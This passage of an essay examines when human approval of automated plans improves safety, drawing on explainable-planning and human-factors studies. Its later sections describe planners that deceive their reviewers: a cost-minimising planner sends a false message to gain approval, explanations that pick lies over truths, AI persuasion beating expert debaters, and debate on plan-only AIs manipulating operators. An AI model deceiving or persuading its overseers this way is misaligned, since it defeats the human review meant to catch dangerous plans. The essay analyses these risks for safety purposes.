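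Approval also settles who is responsible. Carreno, Le Bras and colleagues, in *An Integrated Framework for Remote Planning*, describe a system for sending robots around offshore energy platforms, and they give accountability as one reason to keep a human supervisor. But a supervisor who approves a plan without reading it is still accountable, and the plan is no safer. The argument that approval makes plans safer needs four premises:

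1. The reviewer can understand the plan.
2. The reviewer can see what the model omits.
3. The reviewer pays attention.
4. The plan carried out is the plan the reviewer approved.
5. So approval prevents some harm that a validator would let through.

All four conditions have to hold for the same plan. If each holds 80% of the time, independently of the others, approval stops only about 41% (0.8⁴) of the faults it is meant to stop.

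### Understanding the plan

One way to explain a step is to show what it is for. A causal link connects a step that makes a fact true to a later step that needs that fact, provided no step in between makes it false. A program can work out these links from the domain model. For the corrected five-step cabinet plan, they are:

| Step | Fact it supplies | What needs the fact |
|---|---|---|
| cut_power | power off | swap_unit, restore_power |
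| walk_to_cabinet | at cabinet | swap_unit, walk_back |
| swap_unit | unit working | the goal |
| walk_back | at desk | restore_power |
| restore_power | power on | the goal |

The table shows that the technician walks back because restore_power requires "at desk", but not why restore_power has that precondition. The precondition is there because the technician might otherwise have a hand in the cabinet, which the model does not represent. A hurried reviewer could mistake the walk for a formality and ask for its removal. Whoever adds a precondition for safety should therefore record the reason next to it, because no program can recover the reason from the facts.

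#### Contrastive questions

Causal links also leave out the alternatives, which people often ask about. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021) reports 168 questions that 15 people asked about plans in three scenarios. Almost 90% were contrastive, meaning they had the form "why A rather than B?", even if the person didn't state B. The most common type, with 75 questions, was why the plan included a particular action at all.

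To answer, the system turns the question into a constraint, makes a new plan that satisfies it, and shows both plans with the differences highlighted. In the earlier example, the technician can isolate the cabinet with a manual breaker, and the planner selects this option when the technician's time has a cost of 2 per minute. If the reviewer asks why the plan doesn't use the software instead, the system adds a constraint that excludes the breaker. The new plan has a cost 8 higher but finishes six minutes sooner. The reviewer may prefer that plan, or may ask where the modeller got the figure of 20 for disrupting the row. Both responses are judgements about cost, and contrastive questions help most with these judgements.

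The constraint only narrows the original problem, so a reviewer can adopt any plan that satisfies it and still have a valid plan for the original problem. Questions can also improve a plan. When Krarup and colleagues tested the system with randomly generated questions, one question cut a plan's duration of 256 by about a third, because the planner's first plan was far from optimal.

The alternative plan can also include a reviewer's suggestion in a way that makes it look pointless. If a reviewer asks why the plan does not use the breaker, a planner that doesn't look for an optimal plan might have the technician open the breaker, close it again, and then let the software cut the power as before. Krarup and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee that a suggested action contributes to the goal.

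In the same tests, the planner had between three and six minutes to answer each question and failed on 86 of 840. It did worst on the type of question that people had asked most often, which required a new plan that left out an action from the original. It failed on 30 of 120 of these. It had not proved any of those 30 impossible, so a reviewer would not know whether the action was essential or the planner had run out of time. The unsolvability certificates described earlier would settle some of these cases.

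User studies have mostly measured whether people like such explanations. Krarup and colleagues divided 20 people into two groups. Both could ask questions and see the alternative plans, but only one group saw the differences highlighted. That group's median satisfaction was 4 out of 5, compared with 3 for the other. In *A User Study on Contrastive Explanations for Multi-Effector Temporal Planning*, Liu, McAreavey and Liu (2024) had 128 people review a week's schedule for the appliances and battery in a home, and let about half of them ask contrastive questions. Those who could ask were significantly more satisfied with both schedules in the study. They also rated both as slightly easier to understand, but the difference in understanding wasn't significant for either schedule.

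*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) studies programs that choose actions from explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. It reports that in some scenarios people given no explanation were more confident in the system than people given a full one. The paper treats this as a risk of poor or overlong explanations. If a plan is dangerous, though, lower confidence is the right result for the person approving it. Measuring reviewers' satisfaction or confidence does not show whether they can tell a bad plan from a good one.

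#### Model reconciliation

A reviewer may find a plan strange because they have a different picture of how the world works. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, propose explaining a plan by correcting that picture. If *M* is the reviewer's model and π is the plan, an explanation is a set of corrections *E* such that

π is an optimal plan in *M* + *E*

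and the planner looks for the smallest such set. It starts from the reviewer's model and tries corrections until the plan comes out as the best available.

In one example, a robot must tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves, or it may topple over. Tucking the arm also makes it crouch. Someone who doesn't know this expects the robot to pick up a block, move and put it down, so tucking the arm looks like a waste of time. Adding one fact to the person's model, that moving requires a tucked arm, is enough to make the robot's plan the best plan in that model too.

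The person still does not know that moving requires crouching, or that tucking the arm makes the robot crouch. If they later learn only that moving requires crouching, the plan will look impossible, because no step in their model of it makes the robot crouch. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if no later correction can undo it in this way, but such explanations have to include more. In the cabinet example, a reviewer who doesn't know that restore_power requires "at desk" will think the walk back is unnecessary. Telling them that one precondition is enough to explain the walk.

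Short explanations can leave some differences between the human's and the planner's models uncorrected. In a search-and-rescue example from *Expectation-Aware Planning* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2019), a robot's map of a damaged building differs from its commander's in three places. The robot explains its route by correcting two of them, one about a blocked path and one about a clear path. It doesn't mention the third, a door that the commander wrongly believes is locked, because the door doesn't affect the route. Leaving this out is sensible if the commander is only approving the route, but less so if they are also about to send in a second team.

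The method requires a model of what the reviewer believes, which is not readily available. Chakraborti and colleagues assume that the planner already has this model and that the reviewer is as good as the planner at finding the best plan. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes later methods that relax the first assumption by finding explanations that work for several possible reviewers.

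A more serious problem for approval is that the corrections change only the reviewer's model. Suppose the planner still has the original cabinet model, in which the power can return while the technician is at the cabinet. The supervisor rightly believes that the technician must be back at the desk first, so the four-step plan looks invalid to them. The smallest explanation is "restore_power does not require the technician to be at the desk". A supervisor who accepts it will give up the knowledge that made their review worthwhile and approve the dangerous plan. Chakraborti and colleagues mention that the person could instead negotiate a change to the robot's model, but their search considers only changes that agree with that model. It would be safer to show the reviewer the disagreement and ask which model is right.

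Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) later tested these explanations on people. In their first study, 22 participants explained routes to a teammate with an outdated map. Those told to use as little information as possible mostly marked the smallest sufficient set of corrections, while the others mostly marked every difference. This suggests that people find this way of explaining natural.

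Then 27 other people played a game in which they judged a robot's routes on 12 maps. They earned 50 points for a correct judgement, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for getting an explanation. After an explanation, a large majority judged correctly whether the route was the best one. But the robot's explanations were always true, and none of its routes were impossible, although the rules set a penalty of 400 points for accepting an impossible one. Anyone who answered "optimal" after every complete explanation would have been right every time. The game therefore shows that true explanations can persuade people that good plans are good, but not whether people would catch a bad plan that came with a plausible explanation.

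A planner can avoid the need to explain by choosing a plan that the reviewer already expects, but that plan can have a much higher cost. Chakraborti and colleagues build this trade-off into the search. In the game, the robot's best routes had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections, while routes that needed no corrections had a cost of 16. Participants still asked for an explanation about a third of the time when the route was already the best one on their own map.

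### Seeing what the model omits

Contrastive questions cannot reveal a hazard missing from the planner's model, because the planner uses the same model for the alternative as for the original. The reviewer has to supply the missing knowledge, as some participants did in Liu and colleagues' study. The researchers had left out the rule that the dryer should run after the washing machine, for simplicity and to save computing time. Some participants noticed without being asked to look for a missing rule, because they knew how laundry works.

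Few of them mentioned it, however. The 63 participants who could ask questions made only nine comments about the timing of appliances, most of them about the washer and dryer. Others may have noticed without writing it down. Even so, these people had spent a median of 55 minutes on the study, much of it waiting for the planner, and the omission concerned something almost everyone has done. An omission about high-voltage equipment would be harder for anyone but an electrician to spot.

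The way a plan is displayed can make omissions easier to see. A supervisor using Carreno and colleagues' system sees a timetable of the robots' tasks, a map that animates their positions, and a chart of how close together they will be. The original cabinet plan looks harmless as a list of steps, but an animated map would show the technician standing at the cabinet as the power returns. The map would not show a cleaner whom nobody had modelled. To catch that omission, the reviewer has to know the building or phone someone inside. Carreno and colleagues therefore ask supervisors to compare the plan with their own up-to-date knowledge.

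Reviewers can also contribute their knowledge while the plan is being made. NASA staff did this with MAPGEN, a program that helped them produce daily activity plans for the rovers that landed on Mars in January 2004. It was a mixed-initiative system, in which people and an automated planner build the plan together (Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues, *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*). Staff were still using MAPGEN after more than two years, according to *Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Mission Operations* (Bresina and Morris, 2007), and experience with it influenced the design of the planning system for the next rover mission.

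Someone who helped build a plan already knows why its steps are there, which a reviewer who receives the finished plan has to work out. But people are poor at finding errors in their own work, so a builder is not an independent reviewer. Professionals used MAPGEN for years, which shows that they found it worth having but not how many bad plans they caught.

On 8 and 10 December 2025, the rover Perseverance drove roughly 400 metres through a field of rocks on a route that engineers had used the language model Claude to plot, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*. A signal takes about twenty minutes to reach Mars, so nobody on Earth can steer around a rock that the plan missed, and any human check of the route has to happen before it is sent.

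NASA reports that Claude worked from the same imagery and data that human planners use to choose waypoints, the places where the rover takes up new instructions. This makes Claude's route easy to compare with one a person would have drawn. But reviewers with only the same images can catch a misreading and still miss a hazard the images don't show. To satisfy the second premise, a reviewer needs information the planner lacked. The two drives alone can't show how much review contributed, because there was no unreviewed drive to compare them with.

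### Paying attention

A reviewer who could recognise a fault still has to look for it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people recruited online who worked with an assistant based on the language model GPT-3.5. The assistant planned six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking a flight, then carried them out in a simulation. Three of its plans were sound and three were flawed. A quarter of the participants could edit the plans, a quarter could approve or change each action during execution, a quarter could do both, and the rest could do neither. All participants said whether they trusted each plan to give the correct outcome.

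Everyone in the two groups that could not edit the plans judged the same six plans. On average, they distrusted about 13% of the flawed plans and about 13% of the sound ones. Half of the plans were flawed, and rejecting the distrusted ones would have left that share unchanged.

These findings may not generalise far, because the participants had little at stake and GPT-3.5 is now a very old model. The flawed plans were also all for tasks that people in a pilot study had considered riskier than the tasks with sound plans. Some of the flaws were hard to see. In one task, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and also sell 5,000 dollars. The plan put both transactions in a single step, but the assistant performs only one action per step, so it skipped one. A tutorial had explained this rule, but anyone who checked the plan against the request would have found nothing missing. Reviewers need to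 know how the executor will interpret a plan as well as what it contains.

Editing did not help much either. He and colleagues scored each plan from 1 to 5:

| Task | Original plan | After editing, average in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 2.0 | 2.3 and 2.4 |
| Credit card payment | 3.0 | 2.9 and 2.9 |
| Television repair | 3.0 | 2.7 and 2.9 |
| Alarm | 5.0 | 4.3 and 4.8 |
| Flight | 5.0 | 4.6 and 4.8 |
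| Trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.7 and 4.6 |

Editing improved only the worst plan. The sound plans had no room to improve, so any significant change made them worse. Participants edited free text, and nothing stopped them from deleting a step that a later step depended on. A validator could have rejected such edits, and Krarup and colleagues' method of editing by constraint would not have produced them. Participants also found the work more mentally demanding and more frustrating when they were involved in planning.

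#### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. The pilots who waited for the altitude chime before making their own callout showed this bias. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) mentions early versions of Tesla's driver assistance, which seemed to rely on drivers becoming fully alert again as soon as the system met something it could not handle.

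Experience did not fix this in He and colleagues' study. People with more experience of language models trusted the assistant more but were no better at telling which plans deserved that trust. People with more experience of automatic assistants were slightly worse at judging whether the final result was correct (the correlation was −0.20). More reliable planning systems may add to the problem, because a reviewer who has seen 500 good plans in a row has good reason to expect another, much as the Helios pilots presumably expected the pressure switch to be set correctly.

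The rate at which people approve an AI agent's requests is easy to record but hard to interpret. Suppose that one plan in 100 is dangerous. A reviewer who rejects only the dangerous plans and a reviewer who rejects one plan in 100 at random both have an approval rate of 99%, but the second stops only one in 100 of the dangerous plans. The important measure is the share of bad plans that a reviewer catches, which an organisation can calculate only if it knows which plans are bad.

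An organisation could test its reviewers by occasionally giving them a faulty plan that nobody will carry out. A reviewer who misses a quarter of faults has only about a 6% chance of catching all ten in a set of ten planted faults, so even a small test would be informative. The planted faults need to resemble real ones, because reviewers who learn to spot missing preconditions in a list may still overlook a physical hazard such as a wet floor.

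The approval request can also be designed to require some attention. The software could show the question "Where will the technician be when the power comes back?" and display the "approve" button only after the reviewer answers. For the original four-step plan, the correct answer is "at the cabinet", and a reviewer who has just typed that is likely to stop before approving it.

### Carrying out the plan that was approved

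The last premise fails easily, because people depart from the plan and the planner then makes a new one. A plan may also leave choices open. In He and colleagues' travel task, the original plan was sound, but the assistant often picked an itinerary that did not match the request. Approving the plan did not prevent these later errors. The final result was correct for 3% to 6% of participants who could not intervene during execution, and for 22% to 23% of those who could. On Mars, too, NASA's map of the second drive shows the planned route and the route driven as separate lines.

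How much this matters depends on what the reviewer approved:

| Object of approval | What can change without asking again | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| An exact sequence of actions | nothing | frequent interruptions |
| A policy | whatever its branches cover | too much to read |
| Any plan within stated limits | whatever the limits don't mention | plans that nobody pictured |

An exact sequence is the easiest to understand. But a reviewer who has to approve every retry will soon approve retries without looking, so a strict rule on the fourth premise can undermine the third.

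A policy avoids the interruptions by settling the responses in advance, but the reviewer then has to read them. A policy can have more than a thousand branches, and few people will read them all carefully. It would help to summarize facts such as the worst outcome of any branch and the longest time the power could be off. The reviewer would then in effect be approving limits on what can happen, rather than each response.

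If the reviewer approves limits, they might allow any plan that keeps the power off whenever the cabinet door is open, keeps the outage to 14 minutes or less, and gives all the manual work to Ann. A validator can check each new plan against these limits instantly. But a plan could meet them all and still switch the power off and on six times, which could damage equipment. The reviewer would have to foresee such problems without a specific plan to look at, which makes the second premise harder to satisfy. It seems best for the reviewer to approve both a specific plan, which they can picture, and limits on how far later versions may depart from it.

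Replanning should require fresh approval when it removes one of the reviewer's reasons for saying yes. For the cabinet:

| What happens | Fresh approval? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The technician already has the spare, so the new plan skips fetching it | no | nothing the reviewer relied on has changed |
| The first swap fails, and the reviewer had allowed three attempts | no | the approval covers it |
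| Bob takes over from Ann | yes | Bob may lack the training, and has not agreed |
| The power stays on after cut_power | yes | the model is wrong about something important |
| The new plan restores the power and leaves the unit faulty | yes | the goal has changed |

The live cabinet is the most important of these. A planner can often find another valid plan after a surprise, but it uses the same model that failed to predict the surprise. The reviewer's first judgement, that the model is right, is now in doubt, and a new plan from that model does not remove the doubt.

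Carreno and colleagues' system is more permissive. If an action fails, it cancels the remaining actions and makes a new plan. The supervisor can stop the mission at any time, but the paper doesn't describe a new approval step for the replacement plan. The system can also adjust an action without replanning, for instance by telling a robot that is running late to go faster. The steps stay the same, but a faster robot may be more dangerous to anyone nearby, which is a reason to state limits on speed and force as well as on the choice of actions.

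Small changes can also add up. If each new plan may extend the outage by up to five minutes beyond the last one, three rounds of replanning can add fifteen minutes without breaking the rule. The software should therefore compare each new plan with the one the reviewer approved.

Asking for approval also takes time, and the planner does not control how long. If the cabinet's battery lasts 14 minutes and the swap fails after 10, the reviewer has four minutes to answer and may be unavailable. A plan that might need fresh approval should therefore include a safe way to wait, such as closing the door on the old unit and restoring the power. The reviewer can approve that fallback at the beginning. Steps that only make things safer, like cutting the power when someone is in danger, should never have to wait for approval.

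### A say for the people assigned manual steps

The reviewer is often not the person who will do the work. Participants in Liu and colleagues' study judged schedules for two fictional people, Alice and Bob, and would not have to do tasks such as emptying the washing machine themselves. Similarly, a supervisor who approves a repair at three in the morning may not be the one who carries it out.

In the cabinet model, the technician already has to agree before swapping the unit. But the danger in the original plan comes from restore_power, a step the software performs. A technician who sees only "swap the unit" could reasonably agree and still get hurt. For the agreement to mean much, technicians need to see every step that affects them while they are exposed, including those that machines and other people carry out.

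There are two good reasons to give the people who carry out the actions a say in the plan as well. They tend to know what the model omits, such as the cable that blocks the unit, so they can help with the second premise. They also bear the physical risk, while the reviewer mostly bears the blame, so they and the reviewer may disagree about how much danger is acceptable.

One objection is that asking workers to approve a plan slows the work and gives each of them a veto over the whole job. Workers may object for reasons unrelated to safety, and they know only part of the situation. A technician may not know that a hospital depends on the equipment. Asking workers also protects them less than it appears to if they feel unable to refuse their employer.

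These objections apply to letting the technician decide whether the job goes ahead, but not to letting them refuse their own part in it. If they refuse, the planner can look for someone else, but the reviewer should be told the reason because it may also apply to the next person, as a wet floor would. The technician's agreement should not replace the reviewer's approval, because a technician who has done the job many times may be the person least likely to notice that today's plan is different.

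## Review of plans made by a system that models its reviewers

A reviewer usually judges a plan after the planner has finished it. But a planner can also treat the judgement as a step in the plan, just as the cabinet model does with the technician's agreement and the supervisor's permit. Suppose that no work on the cabinet may begin without approval, and that the reviewer approves a plan if they believe it is safe:

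| Operator | Executor | Preconditions | Add effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| obtain_approval | reviewer | reviewer believes the plan is safe | plan approved |

The planner now has one more fact to make true, and it will look for the cheapest way to do so. In the original four-step plan, the power returns while the technician is still at the cabinet. A reviewer who notices this will not approve the plan. The planner can respond in two ways:

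- **Change the plan.** The technician walks back before the power returns. This takes five minutes of their time and adds 10 to the cost.
- **Change the belief.** The software tells the reviewer that a door switch keeps the power off during the work, although this cabinet has no such switch. The message costs 1.

A planner that minimises cost will send the message, and a validator will accept the plan, because the operator only requires the reviewer to believe the plan is safe. The modeller could add "the plan is safe" as a second precondition, but could define safety only in terms of facts in the model, and the reviewer is there to catch hazards the model leaves out.

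Changing a reviewer's belief isn't always wrong, since the reviewer may mistake a safe plan for a dangerous one. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasion by language models, distinguishes rational persuasion, which uses open arguments that anyone can question, from manipulation, which covertly exploits weaknesses in how people decide. As with the technician's agreement, the planning operators would represent both in the same way. Requiring statements to be true would still allow selective ones, such as a message that the technician has done this job 200 times without an accident.

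A simpler remedy, as with permits, is to leave obtain_approval out of the model so that the planner cannot plan for it. But reviewers' reactions can still influence the planner if its developers use them to improve it.

### Plans that work and plans that work when shown to people

A planner without obtain_approval looks for plans that reach the goal, while a planner with it looks for plans that reach the goal if shown to people. Suppose someone asks for a plan to make as many paperclips as possible. The planner without obtain_approval might list "convince the operator that paperclips matter more than anything" as step 1, and the operator can stop reading there. The planner with it would leave that step out, because a reader who saw it would reject the plan, and the rest of the text could convince the operator instead.

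People discussing this distinction online have disagreed about whether a planner built for the first purpose would drift towards the second. Some argue that it would, because people who see a manipulative plan will correct the planner, and after enough corrections it will produce only plans that people don't object to. Others reply that a program can search through plans without modelling what happens when it displays one, and that assuming it wants to influence the reader is anthropomorphic.

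The effect of a correction depends on what it changes. If an engineer deletes an operator or adds a constraint, the planner still searches for plans that reach the goal, but with fewer means available. If the planner is a learned model and each rejection adjusts it towards plans that reviewers accept, a plan that hides its manipulative step earns the same reward as a plan without one. Rewarding plans only for their likely success doesn't solve this problem, because many of the resulting plans would be unacceptable.

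One suggested test for manipulation is whether reading a plan would make the reader more favourable to later plans. This test would also flag a planner that earned the reader's trust with honest, successful plans.

### The independent-audit argument

Kumar and Garrabrant, researchers at DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2019 that a system that models people is harder for people to check. In their example, an advanced AI system designs public transport for a new city. Its developers first test it on data from made-up cities, including some strange ones. The designs look reasonable and come with arguments and metrics in their favour. Should the developers now run the system on the real city and build what it proposes? Kumar and Garrabrant think this depends partly on whether the system models human judgement. Their argument goes roughly like this:

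1. People judge a design by how good it looks to them, with limited time and information. This can differ from how good it is.
2. Looking good is strong evidence of being good only if bad designs rarely look good.
3. A system that models human judgement can aim for what looks good as well as what is good.
4. Where these differ, a bad design that looks good may be easier to produce than a good one.
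5. So people's approval is weaker evidence if the system models their judgement.

They compare this to an exam. If a student studies past papers instead of the subject, their mark partly reflects skill at passing exams, so it is a less accurate measure of their knowledge.

Some invented numbers show how large the effect could be. Suppose a system produces 100 designs, of which ten are good and look good:

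| | System does not model reviewers | System models reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Good designs that look good | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Bad designs that look good | 5 of 90 | 45 of 90 |
| Chance that a good-looking design is good | 10/15 = 67% | 10/55 = 18% |

The reviewers are equally careful in both cases and approve every good design. In the second case, their approval is weaker evidence that a design is good, because they also approve many more of the bad ones.

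Premise 1 does not apply to things that people can measure or test. Engineers can measure travel times in a simulation, and an electrician can test a door switch, however persuasive the plan's description is. The argument concerns only what people still have to judge for themselves.

Premise 3 concerns what a system can do, and a system might have a model of its reviewers without using it to choose designs. Some proposed tools would use one to choose. Eli's notes on a possible planning assistant describe a simulator that generates hundreds or perhaps millions of plans that achieve a goal, and a model of the human that ranks them. Kumar and Garrabrant call such selection within the system "in-loop" optimisation. They acknowledge that a weaker "outer-loop" version occurs even without a human model, because developers who reject a strange design and then debug the system are selecting for versions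 that get past them. This selection is weaker because developers might go through only 20 versions, while the ranking model might compare a million plans.

Premise 4 is the least certain. Transport is for people, so a system that understands them should also produce more good designs. In the invented example, if half of the bad designs still look good, the number of good designs would have to rise from 10 to 50 for a good-looking design to be as trustworthy as before (50/75 = 67%). Such a large improvement is possible.

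Kumar and Garrabrant don't consider their argument decisive. They concede that it is hard to specify useful tasks without modelling people, and that even abstract puzzles contain some information about whoever set them. They also expect a system trained on human text and video to be much more likely to develop human models than one trained in a computer-generated world. Language models learn from human text, so anyone who uses one as a planner has largely chosen a system that models people.

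### Modelling the people who carry out the plan

The planners described earlier mostly model the people who carry out a plan, not the people who review it. A model of how long Ann takes to walk to the cabinet doesn't help a planner predict what her supervisor will overlook, so it doesn't make the supervisor's review any less independent.

Other facts about executors carry more risk. Favier and colleagues' planner predicts what a cook will fail to notice, such as salt dissolved in water, so that the robot can tell the cook. A planner that aimed to keep the cook ignorant could use the same prediction to choose what to do while the cook is out of the room. The rules about what people notice also apply to supervisors.

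Executors sometimes act as reviewers too, as when a technician refuses to continue because there is water by the cabinet. Suppose a planner learns from past jobs that technicians refuse less often when the corridor lights are off. It could then turn the lights off to save money, even if it had no information about the water.

*(When) Can AI Bots Lie?* (Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2019) gives an example of steering someone without communicating. One of two rescuers in a damaged building needs to get through a locked door but has no key. They block their teammate's shorter route, so the teammate has to take a longer one through the door without knowing why. The teammate unlocks the door, and the first rescuer follows them through.

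Planners can use walking speeds and training records fairly safely. Predicting when someone will object needs much more care, because it means modelling the judgement that is supposed to catch the planner's mistakes, whoever exercises it.

### When explanations become lies

Model reconciliation explains a plan by correcting the reviewer's model. The method is honest only because Chakraborti and colleagues required every correction to agree with the planner's own model. They noted that without this requirement, a planner could give explanations that are false according to that model. *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?*, by Chakraborti and Kambhampati, examines what happens when the requirement is dropped.

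In their example, a supervisor asks a robot in a damaged building to photograph the swimming pool. The supervisor has an old floor plan and wonders why the robot isn't taking the direct route. The robot could give any of these answers:

| Explanation | Corrections needed | True? |
|---|---|---|
| Rubble blocks the way in two places | 2 | yes |
| There is no door between the engine room and the pool | 1 | no |
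| Rubble blocks that door | 1 | no |

All three make the robot's route look like the best one, so a program that searches for the shortest explanation will choose a lie. Chakraborti and Kambhampati also define a "persuasion process" that ignores the robot's own model. The plan does not have to be good, as long as the supervisor ends up with a model in which it looks best. A program using this process could justify the dangerous cabinet plan as easily as the corrected one.

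Lies are harder to compute than honest explanations because there are many more possible lies. If the two models contain 20 facts each and differ in three, a program limited to true corrections has at most 2³ = 8 sets of corrections to consider. A program that can change any fact may have up to 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion. This difficulty is little protection against a language model, which has learned what people find plausible and doesn't need to search through every possible lie.

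Chakraborti and Kambhampati argue that engineers would have to program such lies deliberately. They make an exception for the shortest true explanation, which can leave a reviewer's other false beliefs in place. Sreedharan and colleagues note that one could call this lying by omission, though they reserve the word "lie" for information the system knows to be false. The claim about deliberate programming is reasonable for a program with explicit rules, but less so for one that learns. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) points out that a system that learns which explanations satisfy users may give satisfying but untrue explanations.

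A planner can deceive a reviewer even without giving an explanation. For example, a robot could take the route its supervisor expects and climb over rubble in its way, and the supervisor would never learn that the rubble was there. *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI* (2021) compares such behaviour to a white lie.

Many people accept some deception in a good cause. Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, asked 147 people to imagine a search for earthquake victims in which a false statement would improve the team's performance. Participants were divided on whether it was acceptable to mislead a teammate about which areas were already clear. They were more accepting of a false but simpler explanation, especially when a person gave it to a robot (about 60% approved). Support for the false explanation disappeared when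 participants learned that the teammate would find out, unless the teammate was a robot.

These answers about imaginary teammates don't justify deceiving a reviewer. A rescuer who is told a white lie can still do their part of the search, but a reviewer's whole job is to judge the plan, and false information defeats the purpose of asking them. Chakraborti and Kambhampati similarly ask what a patient has consented to if the doctor withholds part of the truth.

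### How persuasive AI systems are

A planner that can choose between improving a plan and persuading its reviewer will persuade more if it is good at persuasion. In a randomised trial, researchers at the MIT Media Lab found that a chatbot's deceptive explanations could change people's beliefs more than its accurate ones did.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. In most of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and prepared in advance. Many of the debaters later returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have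 said in their place. The experiment also included an AI limited to human speed and message length:

| Persuader | Words per reply | Seconds per reply | Effect compared with unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | (baseline) |
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 points lower |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 points lower |
| AI at human speed and length | 55 | 92 | 4.2 points lower |

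The advantage seems to come from the amount of information. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the restricted one. Accuracy mattered much less. Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of inaccurate claims (correlation 0.05).

Hackenburg and colleagues mention the risk that an AI system with the wrong objectives could persuade the people who audit it, but they did not test this. Their participants were members of the public discussing politics. An engineer might be harder to persuade, because they can check a claim about a cabinet by inspecting it. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, but a reviewer only has to stay convinced until they approve the plan.

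The results suggest limiting how much a planner may write in support of its plan, because a reviewer might be able to check three claims in a few minutes but could not check 37. The system would still be persuasive under such a limit, though, since the restricted AI was as persuasive as the coached debaters.

### Separating planning from acting

A more ambitious safeguard is to build an AI that only writes plans and leaves people to decide whether to carry them out. The AI safety researchers Ngo and Yudkowsky debated this idea in September 2021. Ngo argued that an AI trained to understand the world and answer questions could be very intelligent without being good at pursuing goals of its own. It might then write better plans than any human could, but only for people to look at.

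Yudkowsky replied that "every AI output effectuates outcomes in the world." If a superintelligent system designs tiny machines, he argued, having a person read the DNA sequences and retype them into an email is not obviously safer than letting the system send them directly to a laboratory. He also asked how the system selects the plans that people see. Ngo guessed that the worry was about training on human feedback, which might produce plans that get good feedback rather than plans that are good. Yudkowsky answered that without this problem the system would still be searching for plans that lead to particular outcomes when people follow them, and that a powerful search of this kind is dangerous in itself.

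Ngo then proposed a planner that works on hypothetical situations. Yudkowsky accepted that it might be noticeably less dangerous, though still dangerous. He argued that if someone gave it the real world as its hypothetical situation, it would become the dangerous planner without any internal change. Nate Soares, who moderated the discussion, said some readers would still see a difference between describing a plan and carrying it out. Yudkowsky agreed there was a difference, but said the planner was only one line of code away from acting.

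That reply shows that a planner needs protection from anyone who might add the line, but not that the plans themselves contain traps. A loaded gun can kill someone with one trigger pull, but people can handle it safely if they know which actions are dangerous.

Ngo also asked whether training could produce a system that spends 99% of its effort on the task and 1% on manipulating the people who will carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that a system designing such machines would be lethal if it spent 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators. For the system to be safe, he said, that share would have to be so small that it never completed the thought. His argument is persuasive for a system that could kill its operators undetectably. A weaker system that spent little effort on manipulation might manage only clumsy attempts that a reviewer would notice.

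#### Checking a plan that nobody could have devised

The example of the retyped email assumes that the person doesn't understand what they are sending. If they could check it, their involvement would make a difference. People can often check things they could not have produced, such as a 484-action plan for stacking blocks. But they can check that plan because the domain model specifies what every action does. A design for an unfamiliar machine has no such model, and a reviewer might be unable to distinguish a working design from a trap.

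*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a fictionalised dialogue, adds that acceptable plans may be extremely rare. According to the dialogue, most of the possible plans that would cure cancer involve acquiring resources and power, usually in ways that conflict with human values. Someone who asks for 100 plans may therefore be wrong to expect half of them to be reasonable.

For example, suppose one in a million effective plans is acceptable, and a reviewer wrongly accepts only one bad plan in 1,000. If a planner picked effective plans at random, the reviewer would approve about 1,000 bad plans for every acceptable one. But planners don't pick plans at random, and one that has learned from human plans will probably start with something like a clinical trial.

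Ngo, commenting on the dialogue, replaced "cure cancer" with other tasks, from beating a chess grandmaster to taking over the galaxy. The argument keeps the same form but clearly fails for chess, so its proponents need to explain which tasks are hard enough to require a dangerous system. Ngo guessed that it also fails for proving the Riemann hypothesis. Commenters suggested that how much a task involves interacting with the real world matters as well as its difficulty. This would also affect review, since a program can check a formal proof and can't be persuaded, but no such program exists for a plan to found a company.

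### The open agency model

Drexler, a researcher at Oxford, proposes an "open agency" model, which divides up the work instead of relying on a single system to plan and act. Several different AI systems propose plans, others independently criticise and compare them, and people use the comparisons to choose a plan. Separate systems then carry out small steps within fixed budgets and deadlines, while others monitor the results. Drexler thinks this suits large projects such as building a factory, and says that a badly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection.

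One system might propose the four-step plan for the cabinet, and another the five-step plan. One critic could look for moments when someone is exposed to live parts, and another could estimate the cost of the outage. The software that controls the power would have no authority over any other cabinet.

The division is between roles, so a very capable model could fill any of them. This answers the complaint that the design only works with weak AI, but Yudkowsky's concern about powerful searches still applies to the planners. Drexler would answer that a planner responds to a goal in a prompt, and that people discard most of its proposals. Limits on the executors also restrict the damage a bad plan can do, though they help less if the damage comes from reading the plan.

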